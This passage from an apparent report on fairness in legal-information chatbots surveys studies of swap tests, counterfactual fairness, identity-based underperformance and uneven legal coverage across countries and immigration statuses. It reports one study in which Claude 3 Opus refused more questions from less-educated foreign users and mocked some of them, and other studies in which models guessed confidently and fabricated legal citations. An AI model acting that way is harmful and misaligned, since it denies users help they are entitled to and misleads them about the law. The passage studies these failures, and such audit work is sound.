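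The improvement may be partly memorisation. Each legal scenario has about 15 phrasings, so dividing the questions at random would put versions of the same scenario in both the training and test sets. A model could then do well by remembering the scenario. A separate test with 70 open-ended legal queries is more reassuring. The share of replies that took account of group differences only where they were relevant rose from 38% to 76%, although GPT-4 graded the replies. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the field still lacks a large, independent benchmark built from other sources, such as legal cases from outside the United States.

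They also found that training often made the model's explanations more harmful as its answers became more accurate. In their example, the untrained model wrongly says that a Catholic diocese may not favour Catholics when it hires a director of religious education. After training, it correctly says that the diocese may, but adds that Catholics have superior moral understanding. The diocese's legal freedom to favour Catholics does not depend on whether they are better people. An automated judge found that the explanation had become more harmful in 45% of the legal test questions.

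A further round of training on safer explanations reduced such cases from 435 to 119 across all eight benchmarks. That round used the same test questions on which the problems had appeared, so the reduction is weak evidence of improvement on new questions. A developer who checks only whether the stated rule is correct would miss this kind of failure.

### A shortcut to equal treatment

Before training, Llama-3-8B said that group differences mattered in 89% of the questions, when they mattered in only half. This does not fit well with the idea that models cannot see differences. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose another explanation in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*. A model that answers such a question directly has to work out in one step whether the groups differ in a relevant way and what follows from that. They suggest that the model replaces this hard problem with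 an easier rule, which is to treat everyone the same. Psychologists call this heuristic substitution when people do it.

If they are right, splitting the task should help. Their method has two stages:

1. The model reads two principles from the philosopher John Rawls, one about equal basic liberties and one that permits inequalities that most benefit the least advantaged. It then answers with one word, "liberty" or "difference", to indicate whether group membership is relevant to the question.
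2. The model answers the original question, with its own one-word reply still in view.

Zhang and colleagues compared this two-stage method with four alternatives, including direct answers and a prompt that gave worked examples based on the test questions. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, on the four normative benchmarks. The two-stage method had the best DiffAware score in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark. On affirmative action, it raised GLM-5.1's score from 12% to 79%.

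The study also shows that debiasing prompts still had a strong effect on a model released in 2026. On affirmative action, GPT-5.6 Luna's DiffAware was 77% when it answered directly. When the researchers asked it to answer again without bias or stereotypes, its DiffAware fell to 5%, while its CtxtAware rose from 58% to 100%. CtxtAware rose because the model had almost stopped distinguishing between groups, which left almost no chance of doing so wrongly.

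However, many models using the two-stage method chose "difference" in the first stage for nearly every question, so the method's CtxtAware was often among the worst of the five approaches. GPT-5.6 Luna chose "difference" for 97% of the affirmative action questions, although only half of them called for it, and its overall accuracy fell from 60% to 52%. Zhang and colleagues accept that the method moved the shortcut to the first stage rather than removing it.

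One of their own experiments also weakens the explanation. They replaced the model's first-stage reply with either the correct label or its opposite, and on two of the four benchmarks it made little difference which label they used. On the questions about harmful assumptions, Llama 3.1 8B had a DiffAware of 66% with the correct label and 65% with the wrong one, compared with 46% when it answered directly. The improvement on those questions therefore did not depend on correctly judging whether the groups differed.

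Zhang and colleagues also looked for the shortcut inside seven of the models. They identified the artificial neurons whose activity changed most when they switched the label, and found that disabling these neurons hurt performance far more than disabling random ones. In six of the seven models, the neurons associated with equal treatment were the more active set in over 70% of scenarios when the model answered directly. This fits the hypothesis, but because the method picks out neurons that react to the inserted label, some may respond to the word itself rather than to an idea of fairness.

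The study's implications for law are limited because Zhang and colleagues left out the descriptive benchmarks, including the legal and asylum questions. They reasoned that a wrong answer to a factual question may come from missing knowledge rather than a lack of difference awareness. For example, a chatbot might wrongly answer that a store may ban hijabs because it never learned the rule on religious accommodation, or because it learned the rule but still defaulted to "the same policy applies to everyone". A developer could distinguish these causes by asking about the rule directly and then about the store. If the model states the rule correctly but gets the store question wrong, more legal training material is unlikely to be the main remedy.

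The two-stage prompt would also need different wording. Rawls's principles concern what a just society would do, and many legal classifications do not benefit the least advantaged. A legal version could tell the model to first identify which law applies and whether it distinguishes between groups, and then state what that law provides for this person. For Lebanon's nationality law, the first step would establish that the rules differ for mothers and fathers, however unjust that is.

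The first step should be easier in law than in ethics, because a system can often look up the answer. On affirmative action, giving GPT-5.6 Luna the correct label raised its overall accuracy from 52% to 86%, and a statute can help in a similar way with a legal question. Wang and colleagues suggest retrieval, in which a system searches for relevant documents before it answers, as a promising approach to descriptive questions. The search must find the exception as well as the general rule. A shop manager who asks whether staff can be told to remove their hats may not mention religion, and a system that searches only for dress codes could miss the law on religious accommodation.

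## Changing one fact about the person and comparing answers

Most people who ask a chatbot about the law mention only their own situation, so an auditor has to ask more than once to learn how it treats different groups. In a swap test, the auditor changes one fact about the person, such as nationality, keeps every other word the same, and compares the answers.

In most research on bias, a system passes a swap test if its answer does not change. That makes sense for salary advice, because an engineer's sex should not affect the pay a chatbot recommends. But if a country requires visas from Indians and not from Brazilians, the chatbot's answer should change when the traveller's nationality changes from Brazilian to Indian.

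### What should change and what should not

A pass mark that works for legal questions has two parts:

- The legal content of the answer changes where the law makes the swapped fact matter, and nowhere else.
- Everything else stays equally good, including accuracy, completeness, tone and willingness to help.

The table applies the first part to three questions asked in December 2026.

| Question | Nationality: Brazilian to Indian | Age | Name: Emily Clark to Priya Sharma |
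|---|---|---|---|
| "Do I need a visa for a two-week holiday in France?" | Changes from no to yes | 30 to 70: no change | No change |
| "I live in Leeds and I'm 66. Have I reached state pension age?" | No change | Born 7 April 1960 to born 7 November 1960: changes from yes to no | No change |
| "Can my landlord in London keep my deposit to pay for ordinary wear and tear?" | No change | 30 to 70: no change | No change |

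Only two of the nine swaps should change the answer. The usual test requires the answer to stay the same, so it would fail a correct chatbot on both. The same swap can matter for one question and not for another on the same topic. Nationality is irrelevant to the deposit, but landlords in England must check that a new tenant has the right to rent, which depends on nationality and immigration status.

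A swap test must also count a reversed difference as an error, as Wang and colleagues' DiffAware score does. If the law requires a visa for Indians but not for Brazilians, and a chatbot says the opposite, its answers differ where the law does, but both are wrong. The auditor therefore has to check each answer against the law as well as against the other answer.

For the second part of the pass mark, the auditor can compare what share of each person's own checklist the answer covers, as in any test of quality parity. The auditor needs to check tone separately, because answers about two different but equally clear rules can still differ in confidence. For example, one person may be told "you don't need a visa" and the other "you may possibly need a visa, but I can't be sure."

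Answers can also differ by chance, because chatbots do not always answer the same question the same way. If a chatbot gets the deposit question right 90% of the time whatever the user's name, asking once under each of two names will produce one right and one wrong answer 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). An auditor therefore has to ask each version many times and compare the rates of correct answers.

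### Counterfactual fairness

The formal idea behind the usual pass mark is counterfactual fairness. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Let A be the protected attribute, X the other facts observed about the person, U the background factors that A does not influence, and Ŷ the system's output. The system is counterfactually fair if, for every output y and every alternative value a′:

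Pr(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The left side describes the person as they are, and the right side describes the same person if their attribute had been a′, including everything else that would have changed as a result.

In one of the paper's examples, an insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. People of a certain race also prefer red cars but drive no more dangerously than anyone else. The insurer never looks at race, yet its prices are counterfactually unfair, because the same customer might have bought a blue car and paid less if they had been of another race.

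Counterfactual fairness rules out a correct visa chatbot, because the traveller's nationality affects the answer. Kusner and colleagues accept this kind of result, arguing that even a perfect prediction of loan repayment is not counterfactually fair if a protected attribute influences whether people repay. This is reasonable for a lender who does not want to pass on the effects of past prejudice, but a chatbot that followed it would have to conceal the visa rule.

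Researchers disagree about how much counterfactual fairness differs from demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two are basically equivalent. Silva (2024), who co-authored the original definition of counterfactual fairness, replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that it makes a causal claim about individuals, whereas demographic parity only compares group statistics. The dispute matters little here, because a correct visa chatbot fails both tests.

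### How a statute marks the legitimate path

Kusner and colleagues mention that some situations call for a version of their definition that allows an attribute to have an effect along certain paths. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) developed a related idea, the resolving variable, which the protected attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. Their example is a study of admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. If we accept department choice as a resolving variable, its effect on admissions is not discrimination, though a direct effect of sex on the decision would be. A system shows "unresolved discrimination" if the attribute can influence its output along any path that does not pass through a resolving variable.

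One special case fits legal explanations closely. If the only resolving variable is the true answer, the protected attribute may affect the output only by changing what is true. For the visa question, there are two paths to compare:

- nationality → what the visa regulation requires → the chatbot's answer
- nationality → the chatbot's answer

A traveller's nationality can legitimately change the answer when the regulation treats nationalities differently. If Indian travellers also get vaguer or less friendly answers, nationality has had an effect that the regulation does not explain, and that effect is not legitimate.

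In university admissions, people can argue about whether department choice should count as a resolving variable, since someone may have discouraged women from applying to certain departments. An explainer of a statute has less to argue about, because the statute specifies which facts matter to which question. For example, the visa regulation makes nationality relevant to whether a traveller needs a visa, but that is no reason to leave the 90-day limit out of an answer to a Brazilian.

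A statute can also show that a characteristic affects the outcome indirectly. Nationality, for example, affects eligibility for universal credit mainly through a person's permission to stay in the United Kingdom. An auditor can therefore change an applicant's nationality from Nigerian to Canadian while keeping the "no recourse to public funds" condition, and the answer should stay the same. If the auditor instead removes the condition and keeps the nationality, the answer should change. This method identifies which differences in treatment the law accepts, but those differences may still be unjust, as they are in Lebanon's nationality law.

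Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that statistics about people, outputs and true answers cannot in general show whether a system has unresolved discrimination, because different causal structures can produce identical data. Auditors therefore have good reason to run swap tests as well as study past conversations. Swap tests are easy to run on a chatbot because an auditor can give it two versions of the same question, whereas they cannot send the same person to a consulate twice with different nationalities.

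*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that anyone who uses counterfactual fairness must first choose which alternative worlds to consider. If an Indian woman had been born Brazilian, her first language, job and income might all have been different. A swap test avoids most of this problem because it measures only how the chatbot responds to one stated fact. However, the altered person must still make sense. For example, an auditor who changes a tenant from Polish to British must also remove any mention of settled status, which is for foreign nationals.

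### Facts a user states and facts a system guesses

The visa regulation sorts travellers by nationality, and its annexes don't list surnames. A user who writes "I have an Indian passport" has therefore stated a fact the visa rule depends on. The name Priya Sharma doesn't establish nationality, because a person with that name may be British, American or Indian.

Kilbertus and colleagues treat names as proxies, meaning observable features that correlate with a protected attribute but should not affect the outcome. A system shows no proxy discrimination if setting the proxy P to any two values, p and p′, gives the same distribution of outputs R:

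Pr(R | do(P = p)) = Pr(R | do(P = p′))

The "do" means the tester sets the name directly instead of comparing people who already have different names. This is the test in the last column of the table above.

Guessing a user's nationality from their name could make a chatbot's answers more accurate, at least if most people with that name do have that nationality. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, OpenAI's study of its own models, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge a case for adapting answers to likely demographics if this serves users better on average. But they also point out that names do not reliably reveal demographics.

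Guessing nationality from surnames would be wrong even if surnames were fairly reliable, because who got the wrong answer would depend on apparent ethnic origin. For example, 1,000 people with typically Indian surnames might ask about a holiday in France without giving their nationality, of whom 800 are Indian and 200 are British. A chatbot that assumes they are all Indian would be right 80% of the time, but it would wrongly tell all 200 British citizens to get a visa. British citizens with typically English surnames would get the correct answer, even though the law treats both groups of British citizens identically.

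A correct guess can also mislead. If the chatbot tells an Indian woman that she needs a visa without mentioning its assumption, she may conclude that her British husband needs one too. The chatbot could instead say, "You need a visa if you travel on an Indian passport, but not if you travel on a British one." If there are too many possibilities to list, it can ask which one applies. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) recommends the same two options when a user has not said which country's rules apply. Follow-up questions take time, and a few users will give up, but a wrong guess can make someone miss a trip.

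Models often guess when a question leaves out a fact they need. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, removed the main thing that each of 142 factual questions referred to, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open models asked for clarification or declined to answer in only 34% of cases. When they answered, their error rate was 52%, compared with 39% for the complete questions. Only 6% of their answers to the incomplete questions stated an assumption or noted that something was missing, and the wrong ones contained expressions of doubt about as rarely as wrong answers to the complete questions. The researchers had told the models to answer concisely, which may have discouraged them from asking for clarification. The study didn't test nationality, but a legal question that omits the person's nationality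 is incomplete in the same way.

### What happens when the user's identity changes

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) is the best-known early study of how a user's identity affects accuracy. The researchers put short user biographies before 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science exam questions. The biographies differed in the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin, none of which affected the correct answers.

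In one comparison, Claude 3 Opus answered 94.8% of the science questions correctly for a highly educated Iranian but 69.3% for an Iranian with little education and the same hobbies. The drop for Americans was much smaller, from 94.1% to 91.7%, and GPT-4's accuracy barely changed for either nationality. Claude also refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of those to less educated users, and some replies imitated broken English.

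These models are now old, and the biographies were close to caricature. One described Alexei, from a "small village in Russia", who fishes and repairs old cars. Irrelevant text can also lower a model's accuracy by itself. Llama 3's science score fell from 88.7% with no biography to 67.4% with one about a highly educated American, an unlikely target of prejudice.

Sadi and colleagues similarly found that five newer models wrote answers about 45% longer when users described themselves as a patient, a physician or a researcher than when they gave no identity. An auditor should therefore compare one stated identity with another, because a comparison with an anonymous user mixes the effect of the particular identity with the effect of stating any identity.

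#### Names and tone

Eloundou and colleagues changed only the user's name. They took real ChatGPT requests covering 66 common tasks, such as writing a résumé, and had six models answer them for users with names typical of different sexes and races. A language model then rated the answers on qualities including accuracy, completeness and clarity. The researchers found no statistically significant differences in quality by gender or race. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs of answers overall, but in more than 2% when the oldest model wrote stories.

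To separate stereotypes from chance, the researchers counted both the pairs that matched the stereotype and the pairs that reversed it. If a chatbot is equally likely to suggest a teaching project or an engineering project to anyone, a quarter of pairs will give the woman teaching and the man engineering, and another quarter will do the reverse, so the difference between the two rates will be zero.

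OpenAI's result is reassuring about names, though the company was testing its own products on private data. The result does not extend to users who state their identity. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of signalling a user's age, sex or race to seven models, across 24 combinations of task and attribute. A name in the system prompt (the background instructions a model receives before the conversation) produced significant differences between groups in only one combination, while a direct statement in the user's own message produced them in 20. OpenAI stored names in the chatbot's memory or instructions, which resembles putting them in the system prompt.

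A model's tone might vary between groups even when it answers all of them. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 for career advice using 30 prompts and eight identities that combined age, sex and whether the user was an immigrant or born in the United States. Neither model refused any request. GPT-4 used 0.73 hedging words, such as "might" and "could", per 100 words with young US-born men and 0.40 with older US-born women.

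That is at most one extra hedging word in every two answers of about 150 words each. The study made 28 comparisons between identities on four measures for each of two models, or 224 in total, without correcting for the number of tests. About 11 would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone, and the smallest reported p-value was 0.012. For GPT-4, the gap in warmth between older US-born and older immigrant men was not significant. The design is useful for checking tone, but the results are too weak to show that either model treats a group worse.

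#### Writing style and legal questions

How users write can also reveal something about them. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) placed real conversations before new questions. The conversations came from a collection by 1,396 people whose backgrounds were known. One of the legal questions was "Can I refuse to let my employer track my location through my phone?" Each question was worded the same for everyone, so only the earlier conversation could affect the answer.

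Both models tested, Llama 3 and Qwen3, were less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they qualified for government benefits than to tell men, although eligibility did not depend on gender. The pattern was less consistent on legal questions, where the two models' biases across identities tended to run in opposite directions. Llama 3 gave women more answers that favoured their side of a dispute than it gave men, and Qwen3 gave Black users more such answers than it gave white users.

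The study probably overstates how often answers to ordinary legal questions change, because the researchers chose the questions on which each model was least certain. They also measured consistency rather than correctness, so a group that received more favourable answers may have received more false ones. The earlier conversations differed in topic as well as style, and some users may have stated their identity outright.

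In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues extended this work to 14.8 million prompts and three models, including GPT-5.2. They signalled race and gender through names, earlier conversations and explicit labels. They also signalled race through dialect. A typical legal question came from a worker in New Hampshire who was not paid for overtime. The correct answer could depend on the location but not on race or gender.

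The choice of signal often determined the result. Three models were each tested on three kinds of question, and in eight of the nine combinations, at least two signals of race led to significantly opposite results about which group did better. A study that used only one signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about a third of the time. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, likewise found that models respond differently to a stated identity and to a dialect associated with it.

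The models were also poor at guessing race from indirect signals. GPT-5.2 identified users as Black in 99% of cases with an explicit label, but in only 10% with African American English and 9% to 36% with names, depending on the list used. Another model, OLMo 2, never identified dialect speakers as Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other two models' answers. Telling a model not to guess a user's race might therefore leave some unequal treatment in place, because the model can react to the wording itself.

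Newer models may be less sensitive. On the legal questions, Llama 3.1's answers shifted by about 4 percentage points depending on whether it took the user to be Black or white, while GPT-5.2's shifted by less than half a point, which was not statistically significant. But the models could reply only "yes" or "no", so the test could not detect differences in completeness or tone. Like Kearney and colleagues, Tonneau and colleagues also deliberately chose questions on which race and gender made no legal difference. Both studies can therefore reveal differences that have no legal basis, but not whether a model changes its answer when the law requires it to.

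## How well models know different countries' and groups' rules

A model can ignore every hint about who a user is and still serve some groups badly because it knows their law less well. Rule coverage is how much of the law that applies to a given country or group a system knows correctly and in its current form. For a group g:

rule coverage of g = rules for g that the system states correctly as they stand today / all rules that apply to g

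Nobody can list every rule, so researchers estimate coverage by testing a model on a sample of questions. If coverage is lower for one group, that group gets worse answers, and the system fails quality parity even without any prejudice against that group.

### Why coverage varies

Language models learn mostly from published text, and far more is published about some laws than others. A tenancy rule in California appears in the statute, on law firms' websites and in many forum posts, while an equally important rule in a small country may appear only in an official gazette.

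Frequent change also reduces coverage. Imagine that a model has learned two groups' rules perfectly, and that officials change a share c of a group's rules each year. If the changes fall at random, the share that is still correct after t years is:

coverage = (1 − c)^t

After 18 months, the model still covers 93% of the rules for a group whose rules change at 5% a year, but only 59% for a group whose rules change at 30% a year. The model treated both groups identically when it learned their rules, and the gap would keep widening for years if the developer did nothing.

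Other rules barely appear in published law. A statute may leave a deadline to a regulation, the regulation may leave the required evidence to a form, and officials may interpret the form according to an internal memo. Lawyers learn these practices by handling cases, but a model cannot learn them from text if they were never published.

*ImmigrationQA* (Shportun, 2026) gives a rough idea of how quickly immigration law can go out of date. The dataset contains 17,058 question-and-answer pairs about US immigration, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated mainly from official guidance. Of the 16,065 pairs set aside for training, 47.6% are flagged as containing information that may change. A program flags any answer that contains a year, a fee, a form number or a legal citation. It therefore flags some facts that will never change, such as the date on which US regulations consider the Vietnam War to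 have ended, and would miss an answer that could change, such as "yes, Haitians can apply".

More training data on a topic does not always produce better answers. Shportun trained a small Llama model on the dataset and compared it with a larger model that was not trained on it. On travel documents, with only 246 pairs, the trained model averaged 2.17 points out of 3, against 1.17 for the larger model. On asylum, with 5,672 pairs, it averaged 1.00, against 1.13 for the larger model. Questions about travel documents often have short answers that a model can memorise, while asylum questions tend to require several steps of reasoning. The test had only six questions on travel documents and eight on asylum, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

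### The same legal problem in three cities

Comparing how well models know different countries' laws is hard because legal systems are organised differently. Testing one statute from each country might compare a famous law with an obscure one. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) uses functionalism, a method from comparative law that starts from a practical problem and compares how different legal systems solve it.

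Researchers took 100 problems from a Reddit forum where people ask for legal advice, with 25 each on housing, employment and family, and 25 on crime and traffic. After removing details that revealed the original location, they set each problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They asked three models from late 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to answer the question, cite the relevant provision and summarise it. They ran each question ten times and kept the most common response, which gave 900 responses. Two qualified lawyers then looked up the provisions and checked the summaries against them.

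| City | Accurate | Minor error | Major error | Model replied that no written law applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 46% | 21% | 24% | 9% |
| London | 35% | 17% | 37% | 10% |
| Sydney | 29% | 15% | 46% | 10% |

The hallucination rate, counting both minor and major errors, was 45% in Los Angeles, 55% in London and 61% in Sydney. Differences this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand such studies. Every question named the city, so it was clear which country's law applied.

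The rate of major errors is a better measure of harm to users. In one case, a model correctly stated that a California landlord has 21 days to return a deposit but cited the wrong subsection, which the lawyers recorded as a minor error. A tenant would lose nothing by relying on that answer. Major errors, such as citing a provision about parole for a question about missing a court date, were almost twice as common in Sydney as in Los Angeles.

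The hallucination rate counts the reply "no written law applies" as error-free even when a law did apply. Gemini gave this reply 75 times, GPT-4o ten times and Claude once. Leaving these replies out raises Gemini's overall rate from 53% to 71%, making it clearly the worst of the three models instead of an average one. The order of the cities does not change, with rates of 50% in Los Angeles, 61% in London and 68% in Sydney.

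Accuracy also varied by topic within a single city. On employment questions, the models made errors in 41% of responses for Sydney, about the same as the 43% for Los Angeles. On housing questions, they made errors in 79% of responses for Sydney and 55% for Los Angeles. Australian employment law rests mainly on a federal statute, the Fair Work Act, whereas New South Wales has its own tenancy statute. Errors appeared in 39% of the responses that cited the Fair Work Act and in all 32 that cited the state's tenancy statute. A Sydney resident could therefore get better help with an unpaid wage than with an eviction from the same chatbot.

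Curran and colleagues suggest that larger jurisdictions generate more online text about their laws. California has 39 million people and New South Wales has 8 million. London does not fit this explanation well, because England and Wales have more people than California. The test may also have favoured Los Angeles because the forum's users are largely American, so their problems may suit US law even without the place names. In addition, California gathers much of its law into a few large codes, which may be easier for a model to learn. Across all the responses, the models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles, 62 for Sydney and 78 for London.

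### European and Saudi data protection law

Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, tested three newer, free models in July 2026 and found a much larger gap between two data protection laws, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law. Most of the 120 questions asked which article governs a particular matter or whether a named article governs it. Others had no correct article. On every question, the models could reply that no such article existed or that they were unsure.

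| Model | Accuracy on EU law | Accuracy on Saudi law | Correct article named, EU law | Correct article named, Saudi law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.89 | 0.29 | 100% | 13% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.91 | 0.32 | 94% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 0.46 | 100% | 40% |

The first two columns cover all the questions, and the last two cover only questions about which article governs a matter. The Saudi law has 43 articles and the GDPR has 99, so a model that guessed at random would do better on the Saudi law. These results differed little between questions in Arabic and questions in English.

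Some of the Saudi errors show how the structure of a legal system can reduce coverage. Organisations in Saudi Arabia have 72 hours to report a data breach, but this deadline appears in the implementing regulations, not the law itself. When asked which article of the law sets such a deadline, the models named an article in six of nine responses. In two of four responses, they also described the content of Article 32, which an amendment had repealed. There are too few responses to give reliable rates, but an auditor could test for both kinds of mistake in other countries.

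A user would have trouble spotting the wrong citations. When a correct article existed in the Saudi law, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of it. Across both laws, the models also stated at least 80% confidence in 91% of their fabricated citations.

The study measures knowledge of article numbers, which is narrower than knowledge of the law. Companies and lawyers often refer to GDPR provisions by number, so models have had many chances to learn them. The gap between the two laws might be smaller if the questions asked what a company must do, without mentioning articles. Alrajeh also collected only 372 of the 720 planned responses, including 55 from Gemini, because of limits on free use. The gap was still larger than the margin of error for all three models.

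### Citizenship law in 190 countries

Studies of two laws or three cities leave out most of the world. *LegalBench* (Guha and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 162 legal tasks, includes a much wider test, with yes-or-no questions about citizenship law in 190 countries. An auditor could use it to score a model on each country and look for regions or types of legal system where the model does badly, which a single average would hide.

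If "yes" and "no" are equally common, guessing gets half of the answers right, so a score of 55% for a country would show almost no knowledge. Yes-or-no answers also leave out conditions, such as those under which a Lebanese mother can pass on her nationality. If a country has reformed its citizenship law since the test appeared, a model that correctly gives the new rule will be marked wrong because the test's answer is out of date.

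### People with different legal statuses in one country

Coverage can also vary between people who live in the same city and use the same chatbot. The best evidence comes from Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* (2026), which a company that evaluates AI models developed with the Talent Mobility Fund. It contains 262 expert-written questions about US immigration law from seven personas, or types of user, including employers, university advisers and people with two forms of temporary protection:

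- Temporary protected status (TPS) lets nationals of certain countries stay and work in the United States because conditions at home are dangerous or unstable. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides which countries qualify.
- Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) covers people who came to the country without authorisation as children. According to The Forum Daily, an immigration newsletter, it offers them permission to work and temporary protection from deportation, but no direct path to citizenship.

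For an AI system that explains laws, DACA works much like a legal status because a person's ability to hold a job can depend on it. However, US officials do not treat it as a lawful immigration status.

As of 28 October 2026, Vals AI had tested 25 models. The best, Claude Fable 5.1, met an average of 75.4% of the items on each question's checklist, while the worst met 55.7%. Fable's answers met every item on only 26.3% of questions. For people with DACA or TPS, the best result was 63.9%.

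The difference between 75.4% and 63.9% understates the gap, because the overall average includes the questions from people with DACA or TPS. If those questions made up a seventh of the test, Fable averaged at least 77% on the rest, so the gap is 13 points or more. This gap is not adjusted for difficulty, and part of it may reflect harder questions. But on average, Fable gave better answers to employers, students and other users than to people who can lose their job or face deportation if they act on a mistake.

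Recent changes in the law probably explain some of the difference. The models met 64.0% of checklist items on established law, but only 7.3% of those on rules from 2025 and 2026. A short calculation shows how this could produce a gap between groups. If recent rules account for 5% of the items for one group and 25% for another, the expected scores are:

0.95 × 64.0% + 0.05 × 7.3% = 61.2%

0.75 × 64.0% + 0.25 × 7.3% = 49.8%

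The second group scores 11 points lower, although the model knows the older rules equally well for both.

Vals AI also found that every model was better at explaining general rules than at applying them to the person asking. This weakness matters less to a student who only wants to know what TPS is than to a TPS holder who has travelled abroad or changed jobs and needs to know how the rules apply to them. Models that asked the user more questions earned credit for gathering facts, but their legal guidance was no better.

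### When a rule expires for one nationality

A model's knowledge of Temporary Protected Status (TPS) can become outdated for one nationality and stay correct for others. Congress created the programme in 1990, and a general description from several years ago is still mostly accurate, but a list of the countries covered at that time is not. The ABA Journal reports that about 1.3 million people from 17 countries had TPS when President Trump took office in January 2025, and that his administration has since tried to end it for 13 of those countries.

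On 25 June 2026, the Supreme Court allowed the government to end Temporary Protected Status (TPS) for Haiti and Syria. The Congressional Research Service's *Mullin v. Doe* (2026) explains that, under the ruling, courts can hear only constitutional challenges to the termination of a country's TPS. FWD.us, which campaigns against the terminations, states in *Temporary Protected Status (TPS) Terminations* that courts have now let all 13 terminations take effect while the cases continue. A model that had memorised the January 2025 list would therefore now be wrong about at least 13 of the 17 nationalities on it. Its answer for Canada, which TPS does not cover, would still be right.

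The correct answer for Haitians changed several times:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | The government published a notice ending Haiti's TPS |
| 28 November 2025 | A second notice replaced the first and set 3 February 2026 as the end date |
| 3 February 2026 | The date passed, but court orders kept the protection in place |
| 25 June 2026 | The Supreme Court ruled for the government |
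| 5 August 2026 | A federal judge allowed the termination to take effect |

The end date in the second row comes from the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. The last step comes from *Temporary Protected Status for Haitians Officially Terminated, Allowing for Their Deportation* (2026), a statement by ILRC, an organisation that supports immigrants. The statement puts the number of Haitians affected at about 350,000.

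If a Haitian woman asked a model whose training data ended in January 2026 about her protection, the answer would be that it ended on 3 February. If she asked in March, she might give up a job she could lawfully keep. With training data up to May, the answer would be that the courts had preserved her protection, which was true in May but is false now, in December. If she relied on that answer now, she might keep working without permission and miss the chance to ask a lawyer about other ways to stay. The newer model is now more dangerous for her than the older one, despite its more recent training data.

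Other nationalities followed different timetables. Forum Together's *Temporary Protected Status Fact Sheet July 2026* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court had allowed the termination for Syria, but that a court order had paused the one for South Sudan. Some of these groups are small, and the fact sheet lists fewer than 300 South Sudanese on the programme. A change that affects so few people is likely to get less news coverage and legal commentary for a model to learn from.

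The answer can differ even among people of the same nationality. According to PBS's *What's next for immigrants with TPS status after Supreme Court ruling*, TPS for Venezuelans had already expired, but some could keep their status until their work permits ran out on 2 October. Another court later ordered the government to restore protection for Venezuelans. On 19 November, ABC News' *Appeals court grants Trump request to halt order restoring Venezuelan TPS* (2026) reported that an appeals court had halted that order. An AI system with information about the order but not the halt would give Venezuelans false hope.

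Some changes to immigration law affect people of many nationalities, while others affect only people from certain countries. Law360's *Immigration Policy Marked By Uncertainty So Far In 2026* (2026) describes a new requirement for people seeking permanent residence to apply from abroad, and a freeze on immigration benefits for nationals of countries under a travel ban. A model that left out the requirement would be wrong about applicants of many nationalities, but one that left out the freeze would be wrong only about people from the banned countries. An auditor who tested the model only with Canadian and Japanese applicants would not detect the second error.

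### What web search and retrieval can repair

Web search and retrieval from a chosen collection of documents are obvious remedies for outdated knowledge. ImmigrationQA illustrates how much documents can matter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the reference answers with access to the source text. When it later answered a sample of the questions without the text, it was fully correct on only 25%, even though it graded its own answers. Some of the questions were obscure, and others may have been hard to interpret without the original passage.

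In Immigration Bench, web search helped models with recent rules, but even the best model with search met only 43.1% of the checklist items on rules from 2025 and 2026. Models without search met 7.3% on average. Part of that difference comes from comparing the best model with an average. Lind puts the figure for models with search at less than a third, which may also be an average.

Search also helped some users more than others. It raised the average score on employers' questions by 10.4 points. University advisers had the next largest gain, 6.0 points, so people with DACA or TPS gained at most 6.0 points. Without search, the changes that models missed included a March 2026 shift in how the government enforces the paperwork employers must complete for new staff. Employers may have gained more because law firms publish free updates for potential business clients. If so, adding search to a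 chatbot could raise every group's score while leaving people with temporary protection further behind.

A document found through a search may no longer be correct. Someone searching for the end of Haiti's TPS may find the official November 2025 notice, which gives a date that the courts later overrode. News reports can conflict too. Axios' *How SCOTUS deepened TPS uncertainty* (2026) reported on 28 July that protections for Haitians had ended, about a week before the judge allowed the termination to take effect. Alrajeh argues that retrieval will not fix such problems unless the collection records which texts are statutes, which are regulations, and what later amendments changed. For TPS, it would also need to record court orders and the nationality each one covers.

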